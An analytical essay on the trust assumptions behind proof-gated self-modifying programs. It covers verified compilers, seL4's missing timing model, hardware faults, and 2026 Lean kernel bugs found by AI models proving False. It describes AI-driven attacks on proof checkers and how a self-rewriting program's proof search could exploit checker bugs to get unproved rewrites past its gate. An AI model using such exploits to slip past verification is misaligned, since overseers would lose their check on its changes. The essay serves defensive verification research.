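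Yang and colleagues also found a handful of inputs that made CompCert crash. They used about six years of processor time to test it. By early 2011, its development version was the only compiler in which they could not find wrong-code errors. In GCC, a widely used compiler, 49 of the 79 bugs they reported were in the middle end. This is strong evidence that the proof of CompCert's optimisations worked, at least for the parts of C that Csmith covered, which did not include recursion, floating-point numbers or dynamic memory allocation.

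CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to some of the rules behind the front-end errors. An error in the processor description is harder to remove this way, because the proof has to start from some description of the processor.

Yang and colleagues also warn that code unlike what most people write, such as automatically generated code, can run into compiler bugs quite often. A program that searches for its own rewrites would produce this kind of code. It could avoid relying on the compiler by proving theorems directly about machine code, as a Gödel machine would, since its hardware axioms describe what happens in every cycle. But proofs at that level are much longer.

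### Lean-zip

A compiled program usually relies on a runtime, a library that provides services such as memory allocation. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, in Lean and proved theorems about it. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes how a programmer had another AI agent, Claude, attack lean-zip over a weekend.

One of lean-zip's main theorems is about a round trip through compression and decompression. For all data shorter than 1,073,741,824 bytes (one gigabyte) and every compression level,

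decompress(compress(data, level)) = data.

The theorem does not guarantee that the compressed data is smaller, since a pair of functions that both return their input unchanged would also satisfy it. It also does not cover files from other sources, which may be damaged or malicious.

The tester removed the theorems and documentation first, in case Claude gave up early on code it knew to be verified. Claude then ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software large numbers of altered inputs and watch for crashes. In about 19 hours, they executed parts of lean-zip 105,823,818 times. Claude also used tools that detect memory errors and wrote 48 test files modelled on known vulnerabilities in zlib. Four inputs caused crashes. The results differed by layer:

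- **Verified code:** no memory errors
- **Lean runtime:** a buffer overflow, in which a program writes beyond the memory reserved for it
- **Archive parser:** a crash, in code that had no theorems

The overflow came from the function that reserves memory for arrays. It added 24 bytes to the requested size, and for requests close to 2⁶⁴ the sum wrapped around to a small number. The runtime could then reserve only about 23 bytes for a much larger amount of data. This is the same kind of mistake as in the binary search, but it was in a layer below the verified program, so lean-zip's proofs could not reveal it. A bug in Lean's kernel would be different because it could affect which proofs Lean accepts. The overflow was present in every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026, and a fix was pending when the tester reported it.

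The parser crashed because it read the size stated in an archive and tried to reserve that much memory without checking the figure. The ordinary unzip program first compares the stated size with the actual file. The tester had meant to keep only verified code for the experiment but included the parser, although nobody had proved anything about it, which shows that even someone who examines a system closely can misjudge which parts have been verified.

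More than 105 million executions without a memory error are good evidence that the Lean code is memory-safe. They are much weaker evidence for the round-trip theorem, because the tools mainly checked for crashes and memory errors rather than wrong output. Claude, which did not know the code was verified, attributed the memory safety to Lean's type system.

### seL4 and the missing clock

The core of an operating system is also called a kernel, though it has nothing to do with the kernel of a proof checker. It controls which programs may use the processor and which parts of the memory they may access. The developers of seL4, a small kernel of this kind, have proved that its C code meets a formal specification. They state what the proofs assume:

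- The hardware works as its documentation describes.
- The parts written in assembly language, which enter and leave the kernel and control the hardware directly, are correct.
- The start-up code leaves the kernel in the right initial state.
- The kernel correctly manages the processor's caches and the tables that translate memory addresses.
- Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are switched off or trustworthy.

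The original 2009 proof also assumed a correct compiler. For some processors, the developers have since removed this assumption by proving that the machine code matches the C code. Further proofs show that, in certain configurations, programs can't read or alter each other's data without permission.

Gerwin Klein, one of the developers, told Paulson that they still test the code that the proofs assume to be correct and the configurations that the proofs do not cover. They also check whether the verified functions do what people intended, how the kernel works with other software, and how fast it is.

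Speed has to be measured because the model behind the proofs does not include time. In this model, an instruction changes the contents of the memory and the registers, and two runs with the same sequence of contents are identical, even if one takes twice as long.

The Spectre attacks, disclosed in 2018, exploit this difference. To save time, a modern processor guesses which instructions will come next and starts executing them early. If the guess was wrong, it discards the results, so the registers and the memory contain what the model predicts. But the discarded instructions can still change what is in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory. A hostile program can then infer another program's secrets by measuring how long its own memory accesses take.

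Every instruction in such an attack produces the correct result, so the proof that seL4 meets its functional specification still applies. So does the proof that programs can't read each other's data, but it covers only the ways of passing information that the model describes, and the developers explicitly exclude timing.

A proof that a self-modification is beneficial often has to account for running time, because the benefit may be speed. The proofs about the lookup program counted comparisons as if each took the same time. On a real processor, fetching the data for a comparison can take dozens of times longer from main memory than from the processor's cache.

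For binary search, this hardly matters. It needs at most 20 comparisons where the scan needs about 500,000, so its comparisons would have to be 25,000 times slower to cancel the gain. The program's store of recent answers has a much smaller margin. If half the requests are repeats, the store reduces the average lookup from 20 comparisons to 4 + 10 = 14. Suppose a comparison in the store takes k times as long as one in the table. The average lookup then takes as long as 4k + 10 table comparisons, which is less than 20 only if k is less than 2.5. A rewrite that is proved to reduce the number of comparisons could therefore make the program slower.

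A designer can add time to the machine model, as Schmidhuber does by numbering the cycles. But the timing of a modern processor depends on details that manufacturers often do not publish. The designer can instead choose a simpler processor that fits the model, as VIPER's designers did for other reasons, but it will be slower.

### Which layers people have verified

In 1989, Cohn hoped for proofs that would reach from software down to logic gates, and researchers have since connected proofs across several of those layers. The developers of CakeML, for example, have verified a compiler for a dialect of the language ML, including its parser and memory management. They have also proved that its machine code runs correctly on a processor design they verified.

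| Layer | What existing proofs cover | What users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Translation to machine code, in CompCert and CakeML | The formal descriptions of the language and the processor |
| Runtime | Memory management, in CakeML | Calls to an unverified operating system |
| Operating system kernel | The C code of seL4, and its machine code on some processors | Assembly code, start-up code and cache management |
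| Processor | The logic design of some simple processors | The manufactured chip, and any timing effects outside the model |

No published proof covers all of these layers for an ordinary computer, but testers can concentrate on the boundary where proofs stop. Fonseca and colleagues, for example, built a toolkit that tests only the unverified components around the verified code in the three distributed systems they studied. These components typically have only a few hundred lines, and the toolkit detects 13 of the 16 bugs the team had found.

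For a program that rewrites itself, such tests have to continue after each change, because the new code might request an enormous block of memory from the runtime in its first minute, even if the old code never did.

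## The assumption about hardware faults

Real hardware occasionally departs from its machine model, for instance when a stray particle turns a stored 0 into a 1. The fault model is an assumption about which of these errors, called faults, can occur and at most how often. Most of the proofs described so far assume that none occur.

### Three fault models

Suppose that the customers in the lookup program's table have the numbers 1 to 1,000,000. The theorem a designer would want about binary search changes with the fault model:

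| Fault model | Form of the theorem |
|---|---|
| No faults | In every run, the search returns the right record |
| At most one flipped bit per run | In every run with at most one flipped bit, the search returns the right record or reports an error |
| Faults at a given rate | With probability at least 1 − ε, the search returns the right record |

If there are no faults, the theorem is as certain as its axioms. If one bit may flip, the theorem becomes conditional, and ordinary binary search no longer satisfies it. The search begins with the middle entry, 500,000. Flipping that number's highest binary digit subtracts 262,144 and leaves 237,856. From then on, the search looks in the wrong half of the table for customers 237,857 to 500,000 and returns "absent" for all 262,144 of them. A search for customer 237,856 returns the record of customer 500,000.

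With the same fault, the old linear scan would fail to find only customer 500,000. The middle entry is the worst place for a flip, and most flips would do far less damage. The two programs are equally accurate if there are no faults, as the proof assumes, but binary search is more fragile when faults occur. Whether it is still the better program depends on how often bits flip and how much harm a wrong answer does.

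A no-fault model also favours rewrites that remove safeguards. Suppose the program stores each entry with a checksum, a short number calculated from the entry that reveals most accidental changes to it. Verifying checksums takes time, and according to the axioms it never finds an error. A proof gate could therefore accept a rewrite that deletes the checksums.

### What happens after a fault

Many proofs about programs identify a property that holds at the start and show that every instruction preserves it. For the lookup program, the property is that the table is in order. The proof covers only instructions, so a hardware fault can still destroy the property. The theorem "if the table is in order, the search finds the record" remains true afterwards, but its condition is false, so it guarantees nothing about what the search will do. The program is unlikely to detect this, because programmers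 seldom write code for a state they have proved impossible.

*Using Memory Errors to Attack a Virtual Machine* (Govindavajhala and Appel, 2003) showed how much damage a single fault can do. Java is type-safe, meaning a program that passes an automatic check can't treat one type of data as another. This lets untrusted programs share memory with trusted ones without being able to read or alter their private data. Researchers had proved the type system sound, but the proofs assumed that the computer executes its instructions correctly.

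Govindavajhala and Appel wrote a program that passed the check but was designed to exploit almost any error in its own memory. They ran it on two commercial Java virtual machines and flipped random bits:

- About 70% of the possible single-bit errors in the program's own memory would give it complete control of IBM's virtual machine.
- When they flipped bits anywhere in the computer's memory, the program took control in 998 of 3,032 trials (33%) on IBM's virtual machine and in 112 of 292 (38%) on Sun's.

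About 13% of the flips in the IBM trials crashed the virtual machine or the operating system, and more than half had no visible effect. Govindavajhala and Appel also caused real memory errors in the laboratory, and their attack succeeded at close to the 71% rate they had predicted. They say the technique would also work against proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a formal proof that it is safe to run.

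For comparison, an earlier study found that a random error in the code of ssh, a program for remote login, had about a 0.1% chance of compromising its security. The Java figures are hundreds of times higher because the attacker chose the program that ran.

An attacker may also cause the errors. Error-correcting memory typically adds 8 bits to every 64, which is enough to correct one flipped bit and detect two. This protects well against accidents, because if flips are rare and independent, three in the same 64 bits almost never happen. But someone who induces errors deliberately can concentrate them in one place, so the probability of three flips is no longer the product of three small probabilities. The attacker doesn't need physical access to the machine. In Rowhammer attacks, a program disturbs neighbouring memory cells by the way it accesses memory. A fault rate measured under ordinary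 conditions therefore can't be used to predict the rate under attack.

### Probabilistic Gödel machines

In a short section on unreliable hardware, Schmidhuber writes that any physical hardware is error-prone, so a probabilistic Gödel machine may be the most realistic kind. The calculation of expected reward would then include the machine's own errors as well as the environment's responses. He concedes that such a machine would have no certain theorems, only formal statements that are true with some probability.

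A simple change to the axioms can account for hardware faults. Both sides of the target theorem are already expected values, so a hardware axiom can state the probability that a bit keeps its value in each cycle. The proof then depends on that probability being right.

The change to the checking of proofs costs more, because the axioms, the stored proof, the code that checks it and *switchprog* are all parts of the same state s. A fault can alter any of them:

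- If each step of a proof is wrong with probability δ, a proof of n steps is entirely right with probability at least 1 − nδ. For a δ of one in a billion and 100 million steps, that is only 90%.
- A bit that *state2theorem* misreads becomes a theorem, with no derivation that anyone could check later.
- Schmidhuber writes that only *check()* can change the *switchbit*, but a fault can change it too. In an implementation that consults this bit before switching, a single flip would start whatever *switchprog* contained at the time, without any proof.
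- *Switchprog* may change after the machine has completed the proof about it.

The target theorem compares two futures from t₁ onwards. It does not include the chance that an earlier fault made an invalid proof look valid. Suppose this is the case for a share e of the rewrites that the machine carries out. If a properly proved rewrite gains g on average and an unproved one loses L, the average result is

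(1 − e)g − eL,

which is positive only if e is less than g/(g + L). For a gain of 1 and a loss of 100, e has to be below 1/101, or about 1%. The machine could try to estimate e itself, but it would do so on the same hardware, so the designer needs some evidence from outside the machine.

One reason to expect e to be small is that a valid proof has to be right in every line, so a random error in a check is much more likely to cause a rejection than an acceptance. Signatures are similar. *DROIDCCT* (2026), a large-scale measurement of cryptography on phones, found that phones rejected a correct signature about once in 25 million checks, presumably because of hardware errors. If the machine wrongly rejects a proof, it misses an improvement, but the guarantee still holds.

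### How often processors miscalculate

A rate-based fault model has to specify how often faults occur. Silent data corruption, in which a processor produces a wrong result without warning, turned out to be more common than engineers had assumed. Two companies drew attention to it in 2021.

*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) reported hundreds of defective processors among hundreds of thousands of machines at Facebook, now Meta. One core always calculated the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156, although it got 1.1⁵² right. A program that used the same power function to calculate file sizes wrongly treated some files as empty and left them out of a database. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reported a few unreliable cores per several thousand machines at Google.

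Google has since published more precise figures. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) report in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* that about 1,000 in every million chips silently corrupt data because of manufacturing defects that factory tests missed. The number ranged from 318 to 1,857 across eleven types of machine, and they consider these figures a lower bound. Processors already known to be defective produced a median of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or one about every 51 days, compared with one about every 45 days for defective machine learning chips.

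Training large AI models provides another estimate, because thousands of chips work on one calculation for weeks. Silent corruption caused 1.4% of the unexpected interruptions when Meta trained Llama 3, according to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026). *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) reports six such interruptions in 54 days. If 16,000 chips were running throughout, that is one incident per 3.5 million chip-hours. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* describes a detection system that found 18 incidents in 35 million chip-hours, or one per 1.9 million. Both figures include only detected errors.

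These errors differ from the isolated random bit flips that the usual fault models assume. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* reports simulated faults in a graphics processor (GPU) that corrupted several bits at once and affected neighbouring calculations together. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance. The faults depended on the data and often appeared only as the chips aged. Some chips passed general stress tests but then failed on particular training data, and the standard tests missed more than 60% of defective devices.

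Passing such tests with the old program is therefore weak evidence about the new one. *Cores that don't count* says in its abstract that small changes to code can cause large shifts in reliability, because a defect may affect only one component of the processor. A rewrite that uses a defective component more often than the old code would raise the machine's error rate.

### A month of proof search

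If one machine in 1,000 is defective, a defective machine makes 0.00082 errors per hour (Google's median), and all others make none, then the average is 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ errors per machine-hour. The true average could be considerably higher, because a median doesn't depend on how often the worst chips fail.

Now 1,000 machines search for a proof for 30 days, or 720 hours each:

1. A defective machine makes at least one error in that time with probability 1 − e^(−0.00082 × 720), or about 45%. (Here e is the base of natural logarithms.)
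2. One machine in 1,000 is defective, so the probability for a machine picked at random is about 0.045%.
3. The probability that at least one of the 1,000 machines makes an error is 1 − (1 − 0.00045)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 36%.

A hardware error during the proof search matters little as long as a full check of the finished proof follows. The error may waste time or cause the search to miss a good rewrite, but if it produces an invalid proof, the final check should reject it.

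If the final check takes an hour on one machine, the probability of an error during it is 8.2 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in 1.2 million. Installing the rewrite takes a second, and the probability of an error during that second is about 2 in 10 billion. Only some of these errors would do harm, so both figures are upper limits on the risk.

A second check reduces the risk by an amount that depends on where it runs:

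| Second check | Probability of an error in both checks |
|---|---|
| Same machine, and the error always repeats | 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Same machine, and errors occur independently | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Another machine, chosen at random | 6.7 × 10⁻¹³ |

If the error always repeats, as it did on Facebook's core, the second check on the same machine adds nothing. Mitra and colleagues consider this less of a concern for complex chips, whose internal state differs from one run to the next, and they mention techniques that deliberately vary the instructions. The real figure for one machine is probably between the first two rows. Running the second check on another machine avoids this uncertainty.

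The figure in the last row assumes that the machines share no source of error. They may share a design fault if they have the same design, and they may also share corrupted data. For example, one flipped bit could change the stored reward axiom so that an input of 11 earns 7 instead of 3. If the first machine then passes its copy of the axioms to the second, both will accept a proof that is valid but relies on a false axiom. The second machine therefore needs its own copy of the axioms. It must also compare the code about to be installed with the code that the proof describes.

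Mitra and colleagues consider full duplication too expensive for ordinary data centres. It is more practical for a proof gate, which needs a second machine only for the final check and the installation, not for the month of searching.

### Proofs that tolerate faults

Rechecking protects the decision to install a rewrite, but hardware faults can still affect the new program whenever it runs. A proof can account for these faults by including them in its model of execution. Perry, Mackey and colleagues did this in *Fault-tolerant Typed Assembly Language* (2007), which introduces a low-level language for programs that do each calculation twice, in copies called green and blue. Before the program writes to memory or jumps to another instruction, the hardware compares the two results and stops the program if they differ.

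Their fault model allows at most one fault per run. The fault may change the contents of one register, or of one write waiting to reach memory, to any value. The type checker ensures that the program keeps the two copies separate, so that one fault cannot corrupt both. Perry and colleagues proved that any program that passes the type checker and suffers at most one such fault either produces the same output as it would have without the fault, or stops after producing a correct first part of that output.

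In the lookup program, a fault might change the green copy of the middle entry from 500,000 to 237,856 after the program has loaded it. If the program is looking for a customer between these numbers, the two copies point to different halves of the table, and the program stops. Perry and colleagues found that this protection made programs take about 34% longer to run. A proof that a rewrite in this language is beneficial has to account for this slowdown and for the harm caused by stopping, which is small for a telephone directory but could be very large for an aircraft.

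The theorem is conditional, so anyone who wants a probability has to add a fault rate. If faults are independent and a run has m of them on average, the probability of two or more is about m²/2. For a program that restarts every day, the average rate from the example gives an m of 0.00002 and a probability of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per day.

But the average is misleading if most errors come from a few defective chips. If errors were spread evenly, a rate of 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour would give every machine a 7% chance of at least one error over ten years. In the example, 999 machines in 1,000 have no errors, and the defective one has about 72. On that machine, m is 0.02 per day, and the probability of two or more errors in a day is about 2 × 10⁻⁴, a million times higher than at the average rate.

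A defective chip can also make the same error in both copies. Dixit and colleagues imagine a processor that calculates 2 × 3 as 5. If it makes this error in the green copy and then in the blue one, the results agree and the program continues with the wrong number. The theorem is still correct, because two faults have occurred and it covers only one. Duplicating calculations on one core therefore protects better against stray particles than against the manufacturing defects that Google describes.

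The proof's fault model also excludes some of the hardware. The proof assumes that error-correcting codes protect the memory and that the circuit comparing the two copies works. The type checker must also be sound, and the machine that ran it must have executed it correctly.

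## The assumption that the proof checker accepts only valid proofs

Even if the hardware makes no errors, a bug in the proof checker can make a gate accept a worthless rewrite by letting an invalid proof through. In the summer of 2026, people working with AI models found several such bugs in Lean within a few weeks. One led the official kernel to accept an invalid refutation of a famous open conjecture.

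### Why a checker can be small

In 1903, the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime by writing out the product 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. He said that finding the two factors had taken him three years of Sundays, but anyone can check the multiplication in a few minutes. Formal proofs are also easier to check than to find. If ten rules apply at each step, there are 10³⁰ possible sequences of 30 steps, but a checker only has to check the 30 steps it receives.

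A system can therefore leave the search to large, complicated and unreliable software, as long as a small program checks the result. John Harrison describes two ways to do this in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006). In systems that satisfy the "de Bruijn criterion", the search software writes out a proof that a much simpler program can check. In the LCF approach, named after a theorem prover from Edinburgh, theorems are a special type of object that only a small kernel can create. The kernel checks each step as it happens, so the system doesn't have to store the proof.

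The release notes for Lean 4.33.0 (2026) describe a bug in grind, a tool that finds proofs automatically. Grind could treat two forms of the same value as different values, and in one case it produced a faulty proof as a result. Lean's kernel rejected the proof. If the kernel itself makes an error, nothing catches the mistake unless someone runs a second checker.

### One proof of False

Lean has a statement called False, which no valid proof can establish. People who attack proof checkers usually try to prove it, because one success makes every other statement provable. Suppose a checker has accepted some statement P and also its negation, which together yield False. For any target theorem T, two more lines are enough:

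1. P or T. (This follows from P, since an "or" statement needs only one true side.)
2. T. (The negation of P rules out the other side.)

Both lines are valid, and T can be the theorem that erasing the program's software has higher utility than keeping it. So a dangerous bug in a checker can be in a part unrelated to utilities or rewrites, such as its treatment of lists or large numbers.

A program that searches for its own proofs may find such a bug without anyone intending it. Schmidhuber's proof searcher divides its time among proof techniques according to their probability. Suppose its language has ten instructions, a valid proof of the target theorem needs a technique of 40 instructions, and a technique of 25 instructions triggers a bug and proves False. The shorter technique has a probability of 10⁻²⁵ rather than 10⁻⁴⁰, so the searcher gives it 10¹⁵ times as much running time and will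 almost certainly find the bug first. The machine then runs whatever program *switchprog* contains at that moment.

### Can an instruction set rule out incorrect theorems?

Schmidhuber writes that his proof instructions make it impossible to insert an incorrect theorem into a proof, and that this makes verification trivial. His design resembles the LCF approach because only a few fixed instructions can add theorems.

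If "incorrect" means "false", the claim is wrong, because one of the instructions appends axioms, and an axiom can be false. If it means "not derived according to the rules", the claim is right about the design, except that *state2theorem* adds observations without deriving them. Lean's kernel is also designed to exclude invalid derivations, but the bugs of 2026 were in the code that implements this design. A Gödel machine would need similar code to decide whether a rule applies to two theorems, and that code could contain a similar mistake.

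The claim also assumes that only the fixed instructions can change the stored proof. In Lean, this assumption can fail if the proof comes with a metaprogram, which constructs definitions and proofs and runs in the same process as the kernel. Lean 4.32.1 (2026), released on 22 July, fixed a kernel bug that such a program could use to prove False. Patrick Hulin found the bug with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release notes, a malicious metaprogram already has more direct ways to get bad proofs accepted. For untrusted proofs, Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator, which this bug did not affect.

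A Gödel machine's proof techniques are programs that share memory with the proof, so the machine's designer would have to ensure that none of them can write to the stored proof directly.

Schmidhuber's inference rules could be much simpler than Lean's, and a checker for a handful of simple rules might fit on a page or two. But proofs about every cycle of a machine would be extremely long. A designer who wanted to check them in a reasonable time would be tempted to add shortcuts, and several of Lean's bugs were in shortcuts.

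### Claude's search for proofs of False

In March 2026, Stérin reported an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 tried to prove False in several checkers. One was Rocq, a widely used proof assistant formerly called Coq. The others all check Lean proofs: the official kernel, nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust, and lean4lean, which is written in Lean itself. In about 72 hours, the model had the following results:

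| Checker | Proofs of False |
|---|---|
| Rocq | 7 |
| Lean's official kernel | 0 |
| nanoda | 2 |
| lean4lean | 1 |

These numbers do not establish that Rocq is less reliable than Lean. Stérin cautioned that the model received more precise expert hints about where to look in Rocq.

The zero result for Lean's official kernel is also weak evidence that the kernel was sound. An old version, 4.28.0, fails the tests that Lean's developers later wrote for two of the bugs found that summer. The bugs had therefore been there for months, and a stronger model or a better hint might have exposed them in March.

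### The disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is about a procedure that takes any positive whole number, halves it if it is even or multiplies it by 3 and adds 1 if it is odd, and then repeats with the result. From 6, the procedure leads to 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture, which is almost a century old, is that every starting number eventually leads to 1. Nobody has proved it or found a counterexample.

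On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof in Lean, produced with the help of AI. The official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported the bug. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, described what had happened in a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

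The bug concerned inductive types, which a user defines by listing the ways to construct their values. For example, a tree might be a node with a list of smaller trees. This definition is nested, because the type being defined appears inside another type, the list. The kernel handles the nesting by generating an auxiliary type that stands for "list of trees" and then checking the auxiliary type.

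Some types have parameters that none of their constructors mention. For example, a list type might carry a label in its name but store only the entries. When the kernel generated the auxiliary type for such a list, it dropped the label, so it never checked what the user had put there. A user could therefore put in an expression that breaks Lean's typing rules, which could then lead to a proof of False.

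People who write ordinary Lean code could not trigger this fault by accident, because the frontend, which translates what users type into the kernel's language, checks the label and rejects a bad one. Only a metaprogram that sends its definition directly to the kernel can avoid that check. De Moura stressed that the fault was in Lean's implementation, not in the theory behind it.

Nanoda did check the label, but it had an unrelated bug. A projection is an expression that picks one component out of a structured value, such as the telephone number out of a customer record. Old versions of nanoda did not verify that a projection named the right type of structure. The expression hidden in Kumar's disproof was a projection that named the wrong type. The official kernel never checked this expression, and the old nanoda accepted it after checking it.

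Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and Bailey's checker was fixed about a week before Gopinathan's report. According to de Moura, Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the kernel fix, suggested another explanation, that models strong enough to find such bugs had just become available.

The developers proposed a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report, and it appeared in Lean 4.32.2 (2026), dated the same day. The release notes warn that the bug can be exploited even through comparator, and advise anyone who deals with malicious proofs to update nanoda as well. The developers also added the case to a public collection of tests. In Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, 15 of the 19 listed programs now reject the false proof. The two that accept it are the old official version and a program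 named "parse-only".

In the security advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) gave a somewhat different account. He wrote on 2 August that no stable release contained the fix, although version 4.32.2 had come out five days earlier. He also attributed the failure to check the projection to the official kernel, whereas the developers attributed it to nanoda.

He proved 0 = 1 in Lean 4.31.0 with every optional check switched on, and Lean reported that the result depended on no axioms. He then ran leanchecker, a tool that replays a finished proof, and it also accepted the proof because it uses the same faulty code.

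Brossard recommends that organisations recheck existing proofs with the repaired kernel. This is good advice for a library of theorems, which still exists when someone discovers that one of them is false. It is less useful for a program that has rewritten itself, because the program can recheck the old proof only if the new software kept it, and a failed check does not restore the old software.

### The August fixes

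Lean's developers found more problems when they looked for them. The notes for version 4.33.0, released on 10 August, list twelve changes to the kernel and related code. Five are listed as fixes for soundness problems, including the two from July, and a sixth as a possible one. Two of the five bugs also affected users of comparator: the Collatz bug and a failure to recognise certain expressions that can simplify to Prop, Lean's type of propositions.

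Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more bugs, which he had found with the company's internal models. Lean 4.33.1 (2026), released on 21 August, fixed all three.

A bug in Lean's kernel made it possible to derive False. Lean treats all proofs of the same proposition as equal, so it must not allow anyone to extract data from a proof. If 0 could be extracted from one proof and 1 from another, the equality of the proofs would imply that 0 equals 1. The kernel therefore has to determine which expressions are propositions. When it could not simplify an expression far enough to tell, it treated the expression as not being a proposition instead of rejecting it, which allowed a crafted proof to extract data and derive False. The kernel also contained a second copy of the faulty test, which had to be fixed separately. Nanoda had the same flaw and accepted the same false proof, but the developers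 believe that lean4lean does not have it.

To save time, the kernel stores which expressions it has found to be equal. If it had found a equal to b and b equal to c, it also treated a and c as equal, even when a direct comparison would have failed. Its answer to whether a equals c could therefore change during a check. A crafted definition exploited this to make the kernel generate a reasoning rule that did not match the rule's own description. Nanoda rejected the false proofs built on this bug, but Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* shows two other checkers, rpylean and nyaya, accepting one.

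Lean's runtime, in which the attack on lean-zip had already exposed a buffer overflow, counts the references to each object in memory so that it can release unused objects. The counter had 32 bits. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, a proof could create enough references to overflow the counter, like the sum in Bentley's binary search. The runtime might then release an object still in use, and an attacker could use the corrupted memory to prove False. The kernel's logic was correct, but the bug affected it because it ran on this runtime. Nanoda was unaffected because it doesn't use the runtime.

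The same release also addressed a risk in how Lean does arithmetic. Proving that 1,000,000 + 1,000,000 = 2,000,000 takes 1,000,001 steps in the small axiom system for addition described earlier. Lean's kernel avoids such long proofs by passing the calculation to GMP, a library for arithmetic with very large integers. Older versions of GMP contain errors that could make Lean accept incorrect results in rare cases, and Lean's portable Linux releases had used one of those versions. Lean now requires a newer one.

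It also limits the size of the numbers the kernel calculates with to 128 MB by default. Before that, a short proof could make the kernel compute a number many gigabytes in size. Checking a proof is usually quick, but even a short proof can take a long time to check if one of its steps is slow.

According to the notes for Lean 4.34.0 (2026), published on 14 September, Selsam's three bugs all need a deliberately constructed input. They matter for proofs from an untrusted source, not for a project that checks only its own code. This is reassuring for most mathematicians, but a proof gate gets its proofs from a search that will use any route to the target theorem, so it has to treat that search as an untrusted source even if nobody involved is malicious.

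### What a second checker adds

The obvious precaution is to require two checkers to accept every proof. If each checker accepts 1 in 1,000 invalid proofs and their errors are independent, only 1 in 1,000,000 invalid proofs will pass both.

But suppose that a share c of the first checker's errors come from flaws that the second has too, and that the rest are independent. With p for the error rate of each checker, the probability that both accept an invalid proof is

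p(c + (1 − c)p).

| Share of errors in common (c) | Both accept an invalid proof |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | About 1 in 9,900 |
| ⅓ | About 1 in 3,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 |

If the two checkers share only a tenth of their flaws, the pair is about a hundred times less reliable than it would be if they failed independently. Improving the second checker without fixing the shared flaws hardly helps, because those flaws account for nearly all the remaining risk.

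Nanoda shared one of Selsam's three bugs, which would correspond to a c of one third. Three bugs are far too few to estimate c, but they are enough to reject the assumption that it is zero. Programmers who implement the same rules may introduce the same flaws because they find the same passage difficult or read each other's code. Lean4lean had the Collatz bug because its code for inductive types is a port of the official kernel's.

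The formula also treats invalid proofs as if they arrived at random, but the Collatz disproof defeated two checkers with different flaws by including an error suited to each. A search that can do this can succeed whenever both checkers have an exploitable bug at the same time. Suppose each has one on a tenth of all days, independently of the other. Both are then vulnerable on 1% of days, or three to four days a year. A single invalid proof submitted on a random day would be unlikely to pass, but a program that submits proofs all year will also submit them on the days when both checkers are vulnerable. Keeping both checkers up to date is therefore important, because once the bug in either one was fixed, its current version would have rejected the disproof.

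### More kernels or smaller ones

De Moura concludes that Lean needs several kernels. In slides published in June, before the Collatz case, Lean (2026) argued that disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. Anyone can write a kernel and submit it to Lean's public tests. In the postmortem, de Moura maintained that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the disproof needed two distinct bugs in two programs. Brossard quotes his comment on the bug report that such attacks are "going to keep happening."

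Paulson, who also replied to Fetzer, developed the proof assistant Isabelle. In response to the Collatz case, his post *Why is it all in the kernel?* on his blog Machine Logic argues for smaller kernels. In Isabelle's main logic, a package outside the kernel constructs each inductive type from simpler notions, and the kernel checks every step. If the package omits a check, the worst result should be a failed construction, much as grind's faulty proof failed in Lean.

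The bugs of July and August fit this argument. They were in the handling of nested types, a cache, memory management and fast arithmetic, all of which go beyond applying rules. But inductive types belong to the foundations of Lean's logic, so its developers could not simply move them out of the kernel. Without the cache and the fast arithmetic, large proofs would be slow to check. A small kernel can also have bugs. Paulson points out that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle, and that for all he knows someone will discover a monstrous one tomorrow.

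The two proposals support each other, because a smaller kernel is easier to write a second time from scratch. Several large kernels that reuse one another's difficult parts would offer much less protection than you would expect from their number. For a proof gate, the better choice is probably a small, slow checker for the final decision, which is needed only once per rewrite, and a faster one to help the search.

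Some groups have gone further and tried to verify the checkers themselves, which raises the question of what checks that proof.

### Valid proofs that people misread

Schmalz (2012) asked on a mailing list whether any theorem prover gave stronger guarantees of soundness than Isabelle, and whether there was evidence that the difference mattered in practice. Paulson replied that he had never seen a piece of work spoilt by a soundness bug in a theorem prover, but had seen many spoilt by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties. He wrote this before AI models could search for kernel bugs, but the other problems remain, and improving the kernel would not remove them.

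A user can also be mistaken about which statement a system has proved. Freek Wiedijk called a proof assistant "Pollack-inconsistent", after the computer scientist Randy Pollack, if it can display a theorem in a form that reads as a false statement. Suppose a system lets users choose how it prints the names they define, and someone defines a constant with the value 0 that prints as "1". The system can then display the theorem "1 = 0", although the kernel has correctly proved only that the constant equals 0. Wiedijk's test is whether a system reads its own printed output back as the same formula. Many proof assistants of the time failed it.

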